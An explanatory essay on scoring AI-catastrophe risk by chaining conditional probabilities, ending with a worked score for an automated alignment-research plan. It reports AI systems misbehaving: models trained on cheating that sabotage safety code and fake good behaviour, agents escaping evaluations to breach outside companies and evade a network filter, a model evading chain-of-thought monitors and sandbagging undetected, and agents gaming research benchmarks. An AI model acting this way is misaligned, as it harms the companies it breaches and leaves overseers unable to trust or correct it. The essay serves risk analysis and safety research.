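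Max replied that calling an estimate conditional does not make it a good one. He objected most strongly to the blogger's appeal at each step to an "outside view", a general sense that controversial claims are often wrong. As an example, he divided the next hundred years into single years and supposed that humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each one, given that it has survived so far. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 63% chance of extinction within the century, even though 99% may sound cautious for a single year such as 2093. General doubt about an argument should lower the total once. Taking 10% off each of five stages because of the same doubt lowers the total by 41%.

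Correlation could matter most between the two alignment stages. Bentham's Bulldog gave ordinary training a 70% chance of working, and gave more sophisticated methods a 70% chance if ordinary training failed. But that failure would be evidence that alignment is hard, so the later methods might well be less likely to succeed. If their chance dropped to 50%, the total would rise from 2.6% to 4.3%. If the chance of a successful shutdown also dropped from 60% to 40%, the total would reach 6.5%. The two alignment stages may also overlap. Max first took the second stage to mean only reinforcement learning from human feedback, then learned from Bentham's Bulldog that it meant present-day alignment methods in general. This broader meaning leaves fewer methods for the third stage.

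Max listed routes to disaster that the five stages leave out. A single rogue system might threaten everyone with a weapon even if most AI systems were aligned, or people might gradually give up power to compete. Somebody could also use an obedient AI to commit a terrible act. Bentham's Bulldog had separately given this last possibility 8%, about three times his 2.6% estimate for misalignment. Quoting the 2.6% as the total risk from AI therefore leaves out most of the risk he described.

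The two discussed the stages before Max published, and Bentham's Bulldog agreed that Max had paraphrased them accurately. He explained that the 10% covers the whole future, not just this century, and includes the possibility of a global ban. He also conceded that current AI models have seemed harmless more because they do not act much on their own than because they are nice, which weakens one of his reasons for giving ordinary training 70%.

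Max thought it was a mistake to feel safer because humanity might stop, when the question is whether it should stop. Two of the five stages depend on whether people stop, because the 10% includes a ban and the 60% is the chance of a shutdown after a near miss. Without those two stages, the chance of catastrophe on the blogger's figures is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 7.2%. A government deciding whether to prepare for a shutdown should start from 7.2%, because the 2.6% already assumes that a shutdown will probably succeed.

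## Whether keeping a more capable AI aligned is one condition or many

Bentham's Bulldog treated the success of ordinary training as a single stage and gave it a 70% chance. A pessimist can divide the same stage into dozens, one for each difference between the AI systems people test and the more capable ones they will later depend on. If there are 24 differences and each has an independent 95% chance of doing no harm, the chance of success is only 29%. Whether this division is fair depends on whether a model's good behaviour survives or fails as a whole.

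### Before and After

Yudkowsky and Soares set out the pessimistic argument in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "Before" is the period when AI systems are too weak to kill everyone or resist correction. "After" begins once a superintelligence, or a group of them, could kill everyone if it preferred to. Developers can test and repair their methods only Before, but the methods have to work After, when a failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it. The book's *Resources for Chapter 10* defines the task as getting useful work from a superintelligence "reliably and without causing a catastrophe".

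Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to making a co-worker called Bob the dictator of a country. His colleagues could first make him mock dictator of a town, to see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople can still beat Bob up and refuse him the job, so his good conduct there is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

Developers could try to trick a weaker AI into believing that it can take over, and train it not to. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this tests only an AI stupid enough to be fooled, and that being told about a weapon differs from building one. With a good enough theory of how AI minds work, developers could also read a model's internal states and simulate it having a chance to take over. The result would depend on the theory, which nobody could have tested on a mind that could actually take over.

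A theory can pass many tests and still fail somewhere new. Newton's mechanics made excellent predictions in a wide range of areas, but it would misdirect a spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who offer humanity great wealth for completing one interstellar delivery, but will destroy humanity if the delivery fails. A regulator would have needed a lot of courage to forbid the attempt because of such a small error.

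The supplement focuses on one change, that the AI can now see a real chance to win, and on one theory that would have to be right about that change's effects. It doesn't count all the changes between Before and After. The Newton example is also closer to one condition than to many. Newton's predictions all come from the same laws, so they all succeed at ordinary speeds and all go wrong near the speed of light.

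### Two dozen changes

The figure of two dozen comes from a dialogue that Zack M. Davis published on LessWrong in 2025. Its invented characters, the pessimist Doomimir and the optimist Simplicia, had argued before in *The Standard Analogy*, where Simplicia asked why progress at making machines behave like people was not also progress on alignment. In the 2025 dialogue, Doomimir asks her to suppose that two dozen things change between Before and After. He says that even if developers foresee three-quarters of the changes and devise solutions, some solutions will fail on the first try, and developers will have no solutions for the rest of the changes.

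Simplicia thinks this looks like the multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose the correct probability of a claim is 90%. Someone who wants the claim to seem unlikely can present it as 24 smaller claims that must all be true. A reader who gives each one a 95% probability, and assumes that they are independent, gets 29%. To reach 90%, the reader would have to give each one about 99.6%, or a failure rate of about 1 in 230. Simplicia takes the need for such extreme numbers as a clue that the 24 claims are not independent and that the list is a poor way to divide the question.

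The clue is weaker than she suggests, because she stipulated the 90%, and Doomimir would not accept it for AI. Someone with good evidence for 95% on each item, and good reason to think the items independent, should accept the 29%. Very high probabilities also do not show that items depend on each other. Most of an airliner's thousands of parts are far more than 99.6% likely to work on a given flight, and they do not all work for the same reason.

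Still, Simplicia reasonably asks what the 24 changes are and why each could cause a failure by itself. Doomimir calls the question stupid and does not answer it.

His argument also depends more on the changes that nobody foresees than on the solutions. If 18 solutions each have an independent 95% chance of working, the chance that they all work is 40%. If each of the six unforeseen changes has an even chance of being harmless, the overall chance of success falls to 0.6%. If each has an 80% chance, the overall chance is about 10%. A pessimist therefore needs a reason beyond the number of changes to think that unforeseen changes are usually dangerous.

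Simplicia argues instead that the whole list reflects one fact, which is how well training generalises, or how far behaviour learned in some situations carries over to others. Nearly all of the astronomically many functions that fit a set of training data do something crazy or useless on new inputs, but neural networks tend to learn simple functions that carry over well. One commenter suggested that this happens because adjusting a network's response to one example also shifts its response to other examples that it represents similarly. If so, training against one kind of bad behaviour could improve related behaviour that nobody had thought to list.

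If whether the 24 changes are harmless depends on a single fact, the total changes, as it did for the company's five conditions. Suppose each change is 99.6% likely to be harmless if training generalises well, and 84% likely if it generalises badly. If there is a 70% chance that it generalises well, each change is still about 95% likely to be harmless, but the chance that all 24 are harmless is 64% instead of 29%. If that 70% chance is only 20%, the total is 19%. Treating alignment as one fact therefore supports optimism only for somebody who thinks the fact is probably favourable, so Doomimir could accept Simplicia's description and remain as pessimistic as before.

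### Image generators and harmless failures

Simplicia offers image generators as a case where a long list of requirements would have misled people. A sceptic could once have argued that nobody would build a model whose pictures people enjoy, because it would have to generalise correctly about what hands look like, what birds look like, and which colours and compositions are pleasing, and nobody could solve all these problems separately on the first try. But the problems are not independent, and image generators now exist. Which colours and compositions are pleasing is partly a matter of taste, which makes that problem more like alignment than the other two.

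A commenter pointed out that developers did not get image generation right on the first try either. The first models produced bizarre pictures, and developers improved them slowly, which was safe because a bad picture does little harm.

The image-generation example is good evidence that a long list of requirements can make a feasible project look hopeless, but weaker evidence that the requirements were all one problem. Image models still drew hands with six fingers after they could produce convincing faces, so hands were at least partly a separate problem. The standard of success was also much lower than for alignment. A generator that spoils one picture in 20 is still useful, but Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with a failure that could happen only once.

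Their critics doubt there will be a single test like this. *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* calls the division into Before and After "anti empirical", because it suggests that no evidence of progress from Before could change the book's conclusion. The reviewer argues that if AI improves continuously, people will have more than one chance to get alignment right. They are likely to see more accidents and harmful outcomes long before any AI has the intelligence, misalignment and unmonitored power to kill everyone.

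Another critic extended the story of Bob, arguing that there will be many generations of Bobs, who work as interns, then as managers, and perhaps later as real mayors and governors. For the catastrophe to come without warning, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while being unable to do anything else perfectly. The critic expected people to see several failures of growing size first, so if disaster came anyway, people would have had many chances to prevent it and failed each time.

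Defenders of the book replied that fixing those earlier failures does not provide the missing test. A developer might improve its monitoring after each failure, but it could not find out whether the monitoring catches an AI that can take over until such an AI exists. Training might have removed the tendency to scheme, or it might have left a model that briefly notices it cannot win yet and stops considering a takeover.

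Gradual progress reduces the number of things that have to go right at once. If 20 of the 24 changes arrive while people can still correct the AI, a failed solution to any of them only causes delay. The solutions to the other four must work the first time, and if each has an independent 95% chance of working, the chance that all four work is 81%. However, the change that most worries Yudkowsky and Soares, the AI's discovery that it could win, has to be one of those four. If the solution to that one has only a 30% chance of working, the chance that all four work falls to about 26%, however gradually the other changes arrive.

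After, the period when an AI could take over the world, may never come. One commenter noted that defences may improve as AI does, so that a system which could take over today's world could not take over the better-protected world in which it is built. A misaligned AI would then not be fatal, so this route to safety does not require alignment. But the commenter thought the hope of controlling a superintelligence was as flimsy as the hope of aligning one, at least if development continues without a pause.

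### Training that shifts many behaviours together

Experiments on emergent misalignment provide more direct evidence about whether a model's good behaviours depend on each other. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which a user asks for help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

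On eight selected questions, the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The misaligned answers included dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. Its rate on a broader set of questions was about 6%.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two other sets of examples. One contained secure code, and the other contained the same flawed code, but with the user openly asking for it for a computer security class. Neither set made the model broadly misaligned, so the flawed code was not enough by itself to cause the change. A likely explanation is that the misaligned model learned something general about the sort of assistant that would secretly give users bad code.

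Later in 2025 Edward Turner and colleagues produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The same group also identified a pattern of internal activity that accompanied misalignment in one model. Suppressing this pattern in models trained on other kinds of bad advice reduced their misbehaviour too. Researchers at OpenAI found a similar internal feature, which they associated with a "toxic persona", and reported that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour. When *Nature* published the work of Betley and colleagues in January 2026, the highest rate of misaligned answers had reached about 50%.

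This is fairly strong evidence for Simplicia's view that one fact can explain many behaviours. Training on a single subject changed answers about politics, money and marriage together, and the internal patterns suggest that this was more than a coincidence. It is also encouraging that so little retraining could reverse the damage.

But the researchers discovered the link by making a model behave worse. If the change from Before to After disturbs whatever these behaviours have in common, many protections could fail at once, including ones that passed every separate test. These experiments do not show whether joint success or joint failure is more likely, because they changed what a model learned while its ability stayed roughly the same, and none of the models had a realistic chance of taking over.

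The common cause might also weaken as AI advances. One commenter on Davis's dialogue argued that language models get most of their abilities by imitating people, and that this brings a good deal of alignment without extra work, since a model that copies human choices will not grab power where humans would not. Imitation also limits the models to roughly human ability. If developers use another method to exceed that limit, the added abilities may not come with the same restraint.

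### Failures that needed separate fixes

Other results suggest that alignment is more than one condition. In November 2025 researchers at Anthropic reported that they had given a model information about how to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it in some of the company's real coding environments. The model learned to pass the tests without doing the work, and it also began to cooperate with imaginary criminals and to fake good behaviour. When the researchers asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

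As in the other experiments, many bad behaviours appeared together, but standard safety training with ordinary chat prompts did not remove them all. The model then behaved well in chats but remained misaligned in some tasks where it had to act on its own. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have thought that one fix had solved the whole problem. More varied safety training worked better.

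Another remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The link between cheating and sabotage therefore depended partly on how the developers presented the cheating. Similarly, training on insecure code did less harm when a user had asked for the code to be insecure.

Betley and colleagues also found separate failures. They trained one model to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The model was broadly misaligned with the trigger but seemed almost entirely normal without it. Unlike models that other researchers had trained to comply with harmful requests, the models trained on insecure code often refused such requests, yet they gave hostile or dangerous answers to innocent questions. Refusing to help criminals is evidently a different trait from wishing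 people well, so a test of one could miss a failure of the other.

Some fixes work against each other. In the discussion of the Before and After argument, one sceptic wanted developers to show that present models almost never refuse a proper request, answer an improper one, delete a user's code or lie in their written reasoning. The first two goals can conflict, since making a model refuse more readily will usually stop some harmless requests as well. Another participant worried that aiming for lower failure rates could lead a laboratory under commercial pressure to make a problem rarer without removing its cause, leaving a usable model whose remaining misalignment is harder to detect.

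The experiments fit a small number of partly separate conditions better than either one or 24. The conditions might be good behaviour in conversation, good behaviour in independent work, and good behaviour when the AI has a real chance of taking over. If each has an 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all three is 51% if they are independent, and somewhat higher if a generally good character supports them all. A planner who wants to add a fourth condition should be able to describe a model that meets the first three but fails the fourth, just as the Anthropic researchers could describe a model that behaved well in chats but not in independent tasks.

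### Problems fixed and problems prevented

In his comment defending the chain rule, Steven Byrnes also suggested looking at the record of the people who build the AI. Suppose a team notices problem A and fixes it, then does the same with problems B and C. Byrnes concluded that this team is less likely to prevent problem D before it occurs, even though it fixed the earlier ones. A team deserves somewhat more trust when the stakes are high if it prevented every earlier problem while the stakes were low, or if its system never had such problems.

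The distinction matters because After allows no repairs. Suppose a team is equally likely to be a careful one, which prevents 90% of problems, or an ordinary one, which prevents 40%. At first there is a 65% chance that it will prevent the next problem. If it prevents three in a row, the chance rises to 86%. If it fails to prevent three in a row, the chance falls to 40%, even if it repairs all three perfectly.

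A team might reasonably object that it let small problems happen because they were easy to fix. The developers of image generators, for example, had little reason to prevent every six-fingered hand before releasing a model. Such a team may take much more care when a failure would be fatal, but its record contains no evidence that it can do so.

Several incidents in 2026 give some idea of the record. In July, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. At the end of July, according to Anadolu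 Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April.

OpenAI tightened its controls in August. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and paused other work with its most capable models.

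By Byrnes's criterion, these incidents should lower trust in the laboratories' ability to prevent the next escape, since each company added protections after its agents had escaped. But Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This counts in OpenAI's favour because the company found the problem before the public could use the model, although the problem had already arisen.

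An escape that reaches another company's computers becomes news, but one that a laboratory prevents usually does not, so outsiders can't tell what share of problems laboratories catch in advance. The incidents also mix mistakes in containment with failures of a model's training to generalise. A misconfigured evaluation is a mistake in containment and is little evidence of how well the training generalises. In the Hugging Face case, the evaluation involved hacking, and METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how they would be scored. That is a worrying reason to attack a real company, but it is not evidence that they were seeking power.

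The incidents also do not settle the dispute about Before and After. Believers in gradual progress expected visible accidents like these, which people survived and could respond to. But the laboratories failed to contain systems that were much too weak to take over, so a pessimist can fairly ask why the first attempt with a stronger one would go better.

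## A complete score for one plan

A leading proposal for aligning AI systems much stronger than today's is to have AI do the research. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and its *Research acceleration* (2026) adds that such a system "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar idea called bootstrapping, in which AI systems that people have already aligned would design later ones and align them better than people could.

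*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes such a plan in three steps. First, developers build AI agents that can do experimental alignment work, and confirm that these agents are not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). Then the agents help gather evidence that the next generation is safe, and take on more of the research with each generation. Finally, once the agents outperform people at every relevant task, people hand them the main responsibility.

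To score the plan, we need an outcome and a deadline. Success means that the first AI system able to take over the world does not try to, because this research has aligned it. The deadline is the day that system first runs.

### Assumptions that are not conditions

Shah and colleagues state five assumptions behind DeepMind's approach:

- Developers will keep using the current methods, which depend on more computing power, more data and better algorithms.
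- AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level.
- Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, but it could plausibly be by 2030.
- AI that automates research could speed up progress, which would speed up the research again.
- Capabilities will not jump suddenly if computing power and research effort grow gradually.

The approach does not need all five assumptions to be true, so it would be a mistake to give each one 80%, multiply, and conclude that the approach has a 33% chance of working. If AI stopped improving at human level, alignment would probably be easier. If automated research did not speed up progress, people would have more time. The assumption about dates is mostly a reason for DeepMind to be ready early.

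The assumption about current methods can fail in two ways. If progress stalls, Shah and colleagues expect their approach to "fail relatively gracefully", since the danger shrinks too. If a new method replaces the current one, they would have to rethink the approach from scratch. Bootstrapping also needs gradual progress, because an aligned system can help align its successor only if the successor is not too much more capable. So of the five assumptions, the product should include gradual progress and the half of the current-methods assumption that concerns replacement by a new method. Both concern whether results carry over to later systems.

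The plan's own conditions are these:

1. Usefulness: AI becomes good enough at alignment research before anyone builds a system able to take over.
2. Honesty: it does the research without sabotaging it.
3. Checking: people can tell good results from bad.
4. Time: developers allow long enough to do the research and act on it.
5. Transfer: the results hold for the stronger systems.

Bootstrapping still needs honest models, even though DeepMind also plans to monitor its models and restrict their access so that a misaligned one can't do severe harm. Shah and colleagues explain that a misaligned model under these restrictions would have no reason to try its best at aligning the next one, and that sabotage may be hard to spot in research nobody has done before.

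### Whether AI can do the research

The strongest evidence for usefulness comes from an Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The researchers chose ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods for a small open model, tried each for about 30 minutes on one chip, and checked the model's scores on several benchmarks. The agents could not see the test questions or copy behaviour from a stronger model. The researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced the small model's general ability, and kept one benchmark hidden to test whether the improvement was real.

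The agents' top method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight people with at least a year's experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and together they covered seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and improve their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so some of it is luck.

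The agents did much worse at research when they had no score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent, also running on Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each question and write a paper. The original authors reviewed the agent's papers, scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

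The agents did all the engineering without help, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their budget unspent. They asked other AI systems for reviews, and those systems found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same problems appeared.

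Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers, who knew that AI had written them, may have preferred their own approach. But since both studies used the same model, the difference in results probably has a lot to do with the task. Opus 4.8 could improve a measure that people had chosen but could not decide what was worth measuring or when to start again, and alignment research needs both kinds of work.

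But the condition concerns future systems, and AI is quickly taking on more of the work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the companies' own figures. By Anthropic's measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, agents did 3.1 workdays of work for each human workday in mid-August and 5.7 by November. These figures measure how much the companies use agents, not how good the research is. OpenAI also found that a person had to step in for more than half of its agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours. An illustrative 80% for usefulness allows for fast progress and some chance that judgment improves too late.

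### Honest work, and work people can check

Chen and colleagues looked for cheating in all 1,601 attempts by their agents and found it in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent reran the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Other agents built training data that imitated a benchmark, or disguised a forbidden plan from the AI that reviewed it. None of these 39 attempts produced a method that the study reported. This is mildly reassuring, but the count includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

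Monitors like this one read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation as describing a "substantial decrease".

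Most of these results come from tests in which people instructed the model to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra respected safety limits better than its predecessor, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. OpenAI also found no sign of hidden messages in Astra's reasoning. Overall, the results are fairly good news about Astra's honesty but bad news about how well it can be monitored. The monitoring problem also makes the good news harder to trust, because the drop in flags could mean that Astra misbehaved less or that the monitors missed more.

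Even honest agents could mislead people. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research depends on judgments that people often get wrong without finding out. For example, a model may pass an honesty test in the laboratory, and somebody then has to judge how it will behave when it has real power. If developers train agents to produce research that people approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be the ones people don't notice. Combining results is also hard. Ten papers may each give evidence that the next system is safe, but if they all rely on the same theory of how models behave, an error in that theory could make them all wrong.

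People also have little time to check. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and that people read about 50 of them. They also cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. Their report calls for government action, so it stresses the alarming figures, but most of these come from the companies themselves.

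Chen and colleagues avoided much of the checking problem by studying failures that already had benchmarks, and they warn that their results may not apply to research that lacks benchmarks. The evidence for checking is therefore weaker than the evidence for honesty, so the illustrative figures are 50% for checking and 75% for honesty.

### Enough time, and results that last

OpenAI has shown that it will pause some training for a while. It did so for two weeks with its latest models after its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that companies may have to slow down when they can no longer show that their systems are safe.

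But computing power does not stay idle for long. In the week after OpenAI put extra restrictions on Astra in August, the number of chips allocated to training experiments with that class of model fell by 59.2%. The company's other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Pressure to go faster also grows as AI does more of the work, because each remaining human step then holds up a larger share of it. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as reporting that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person. A two-week pause is also weak evidence that a company would wait a year if the research needed it. An illustrative 50% for the assumption about time may therefore be too high.

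To test transfer, Chen and colleagues ran a small version of the plan. They had Claude Sonnet 5 choose training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet made more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours. Its best attempt used only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

This is the most direct evidence that a weaker AI can help align a stronger one, but the test was easy in several ways. The two models were close in ability (156 and 158 on a common index), the early version had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was trying to improve results on the same kind of audit used to measure its success. Nobody tested whether the improvement would last through further training on other tasks.

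Later models may also differ in ways that make today's methods fail. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried about Astra's looped transformer design because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. The plan also has to work more than once, since each generation helps to align the next. If there are five such steps, each needs about a 90% chance of working, given that the earlier ones worked, to give transfer an illustrative 60% chance overall.

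### From five figures to a score

All the probabilities in this calculation are illustrative. Multiplying the five figures as if the conditions were independent gives the naive product:

0.80 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.09

An estimate of 9% is too low if the conditions share a cause, and the difficulty of alignment is an obvious shared cause. If alignment is fairly easy, AI systems are more likely to be honest, simple methods that people can check are more likely to work, and the results are more likely to carry over. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard.

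If AI becomes useful early, the plan is less likely to have enough time. Shah and colleagues point out that AI speeds up tasks, such as running experiments, that are part of both alignment research and research on making AI more capable. An AI good enough for the plan will therefore also speed up the arrival of the systems that the plan has to be ready for. Suppose the chance of enough time is 45% if AI becomes useful early and 70% if it doesn't, with a weighted average equal to the original 50%.

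| Condition (illustrative figures) | Taken alone | If alignment is easy | If alignment is hard | Given the conditions above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Honesty | 75% | 95% | 55% | 75% |
| Checking | 50% | 75% | 25% | 57% |
| Time | 50% | 50% | 50% | 45% |
| Transfer | 60% | 90% | 30% | 80% |

The probabilities in the last column multiply to 12%. The common cause alone would have raised the score from 9% to 14%, but the tension between usefulness and time offsets part of that increase. Transfer rises from 60% to 80% because honest AI and research that people can check would both be signs that alignment is easy.

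The analyst should have written down a direct estimate before starting. Suppose it was 25%, about twice the calculated score. The five conditional figures now average about 66%, and they would have to average about 76% for the product to reach 25%. Raising checking to 75% and time to 60% would give only 22%. The evidence doesn't support figures that high, so here the direct estimate should probably come down to around 15%.

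### Routes around the plan, and the case for failure

The 12% is the chance that this plan works. Humanity could still avoid a takeover if the plan fails, because ordinary training might be enough, restrictions on a misaligned model might hold, or governments might stop the dangerous system from being built. Suppose, for illustration, that when the plan's conditions do not all hold, there is a 50% chance that at least one of these routes works if alignment is easy and a 10% chance if it is hard. These routes then add 24 percentage points, raising the chance of avoiding a takeover to 36%.

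Without the plan, the same routes would give a 30% chance, so the plan adds only about 6 points. It could easily add nothing, because automating research might make a pause harder to arrange or leave people less time to build other safeguards. If the routes then worked only 40% of the time when alignment is easy and 5% when it is hard, the total would be back to 30%. Anyone who recommends the plan should therefore estimate how it affects the other routes as well as its own chance of success.

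Soares's advice to argue for both outcomes provides a check on the 36%. A takeover could happen if all of the following were true, with an illustrative probability for each given the ones before it:

- Developers build a system able to take over: 85%.
- It would take over if it could: 65%.
- Tests miss this, or the developer goes ahead anyway: 80%.
- Nobody stops the attempt: 80%.

These multiply to 35%. The plan's five conditions all hold in 12% of futures, so about 52% of futures satisfy neither list. A 36% chance of avoiding a takeover means a 64% chance of one, so 54% of the futures that satisfy neither list would also have to end in a takeover.

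That is hard to believe, because in each of those cases nobody builds the system, it doesn't want to take over, developers hold it back, or somebody stops it. A takeover could still happen some other way, but probably not in most cases. If one happened in a fifth of them, the overall chance of avoiding a takeover would be 54%. The analyst has been either too pessimistic about the alternative routes or too optimistic in the case for failure. Until they know which, they should report the chance of avoiding a takeover as 36% to 54%.

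### Which figures matter most

A sensitivity analysis varies one input at a time to show how much the answer changes. The ranges below are also illustrative, and are wider where there is less evidence.

| Condition | Figure used | Low and high | Plan's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 80% | 60% to 90% | 9% to 14% |
| Honesty | 75% | 50% to 90% | 8% to 15% |
| Checking | 57% | 20% to 80% | 4% to 17% |
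| Time | 45% | 20% to 70% | 5% to 19% |
| Transfer | 80% | 50% to 90% | 8% to 14% |

The assumptions about time and checking affect the score most. A firm agreement to wait for the results would raise it more than a year of work on making AI agents better researchers, even though much of the published evidence is about what the agents can do.

The ranges leave out more extreme views. Yudkowsky told Shah in 2021 that any AI useful enough for alignment research would almost certainly be dangerous already. Someone who agrees might put the probability of honesty at 5%, which lowers the score to 0.8% even if the other figures stay the same. That person and the analyst would gain little from arguing about the figure for time.

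Different inputs matter most if the question is whether humanity avoids a takeover. Raising the chance of enough time from 20% to 70% increases the probability of avoiding one only from 33% to 40%, because the other routes often matter more than the plan. Raising the chance that alignment is easy from 30% to 70% increases it from 26% to 46%. That input isn't in the plan's list of conditions, so an analyst who varied only the five listed figures would miss it.

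### Splitting one condition into three

Splitting a condition into parts doesn't change how likely it is. If someone's overall estimate changes when they split one, at least one of their estimates is wrong, so splitting is a good test for the multiple-stage fallacy.

Checking is a natural condition to split, because Bowkis and colleagues describe several separate ways it can fail. People have to notice errors in individual results, judge whether the tests measure what matters, and combine results that share assumptions. If an analyst gives each of these requirements a 70% chance of being met, given that the earlier ones are met, the probability for checking falls from 57% to 34%. The plan's score then falls from 12% to 7%, although the plan hasn't changed.

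For the total to stay at 57%, the three parts would have to average about 83%. The analyst can get consistent figures by dividing up the 43% chance that checking fails, for example by assigning 10 points to missed errors, 22 to tests that measure the wrong thing and 11 to badly combined results. The conditional chances of success are then 90%, 76% and 84%, which multiply back to 57%.

A lower total after a split may be correct. The analyst may never have thought about ten papers relying on one theory, in which case the original 57% was too high and should fall. Splitting other conditions too can help show whether this is the case. If the total drops whichever condition they split, the analyst is probably writing middling numbers out of habit, as Yudkowsky suspected. If it drops only when they split checking, and they can name the danger they had overlooked, the lower total is probably more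 accurate.

An analyst can also merge honesty and checking into one condition, that people end up with research they can rely on, and estimate it afresh. Multiplying the table's figures gives 43% for the pair (75% × 57%). An analyst whose fresh estimate is 65% has to explain the difference before reporting either score.

### Reporting the score and comparing plans

A bare 12% would tell a reader very little. A useful report on this plan would contain:

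- **The list.** The five conditions, with the outcome and deadline they serve.
- **The conditional figures.** 80%, 75%, 57%, 45% and 80%, each given the conditions before it, with the evidence for each and a note that they are judgments.
- **The dependence assumed.** The difficulty of alignment links honesty, checking and transfer, and early usefulness makes enough time less likely.
- **A range.** Setting every condition to its low figure gives 0.6%, and setting every one to its high figure gives 41%. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the range is roughly 3% to 23%.
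- **The weakest condition.** Time has the lowest figure, and evidence that would raise it includes a binding commitment by developers to wait until outside reviewers have checked the research.

The same breakdown can compare plans. Suppose a slower plan leaves open-ended research to people and gives AI only tasks whose results people can easily check. Its illustrative figures might be 50% for usefulness (since AI would contribute less), 90% for honesty, 85% for checking, 25% for time and 80% for transfer. Their product is about 8%, which is lower than the automated plan's 12%.

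This ranking can be correct even if the scores themselves are badly wrong. If the analyst set all ten figures a tenth too low, both scores would be too low by the same proportion and the order would stay the same. Transfer has the same figure in both plans, so changing it to 20% or 95% in both would not change the order either. The comparison would be much less fair if the analyst had split one plan into five conditions and the other into twelve.

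Errors that affect the plans differently can reverse their ranking. The slower plan scores higher if the automated plan's figure for checking is below about 35% instead of 57%. The range for checking went down to 20%, so the evidence does not show which plan is better.

The ranking of two plans is much more secure when one is at least as good as the other on every condition. Suppose developers agree to a long pause once AI can do the research, and this raises the chance of having enough time from 45% to 70% without lowering any other figure. The automated plan's score rises to 19%. Someone who thinks all these numbers are far too high, or far too low, should still prefer the plan with the pause.
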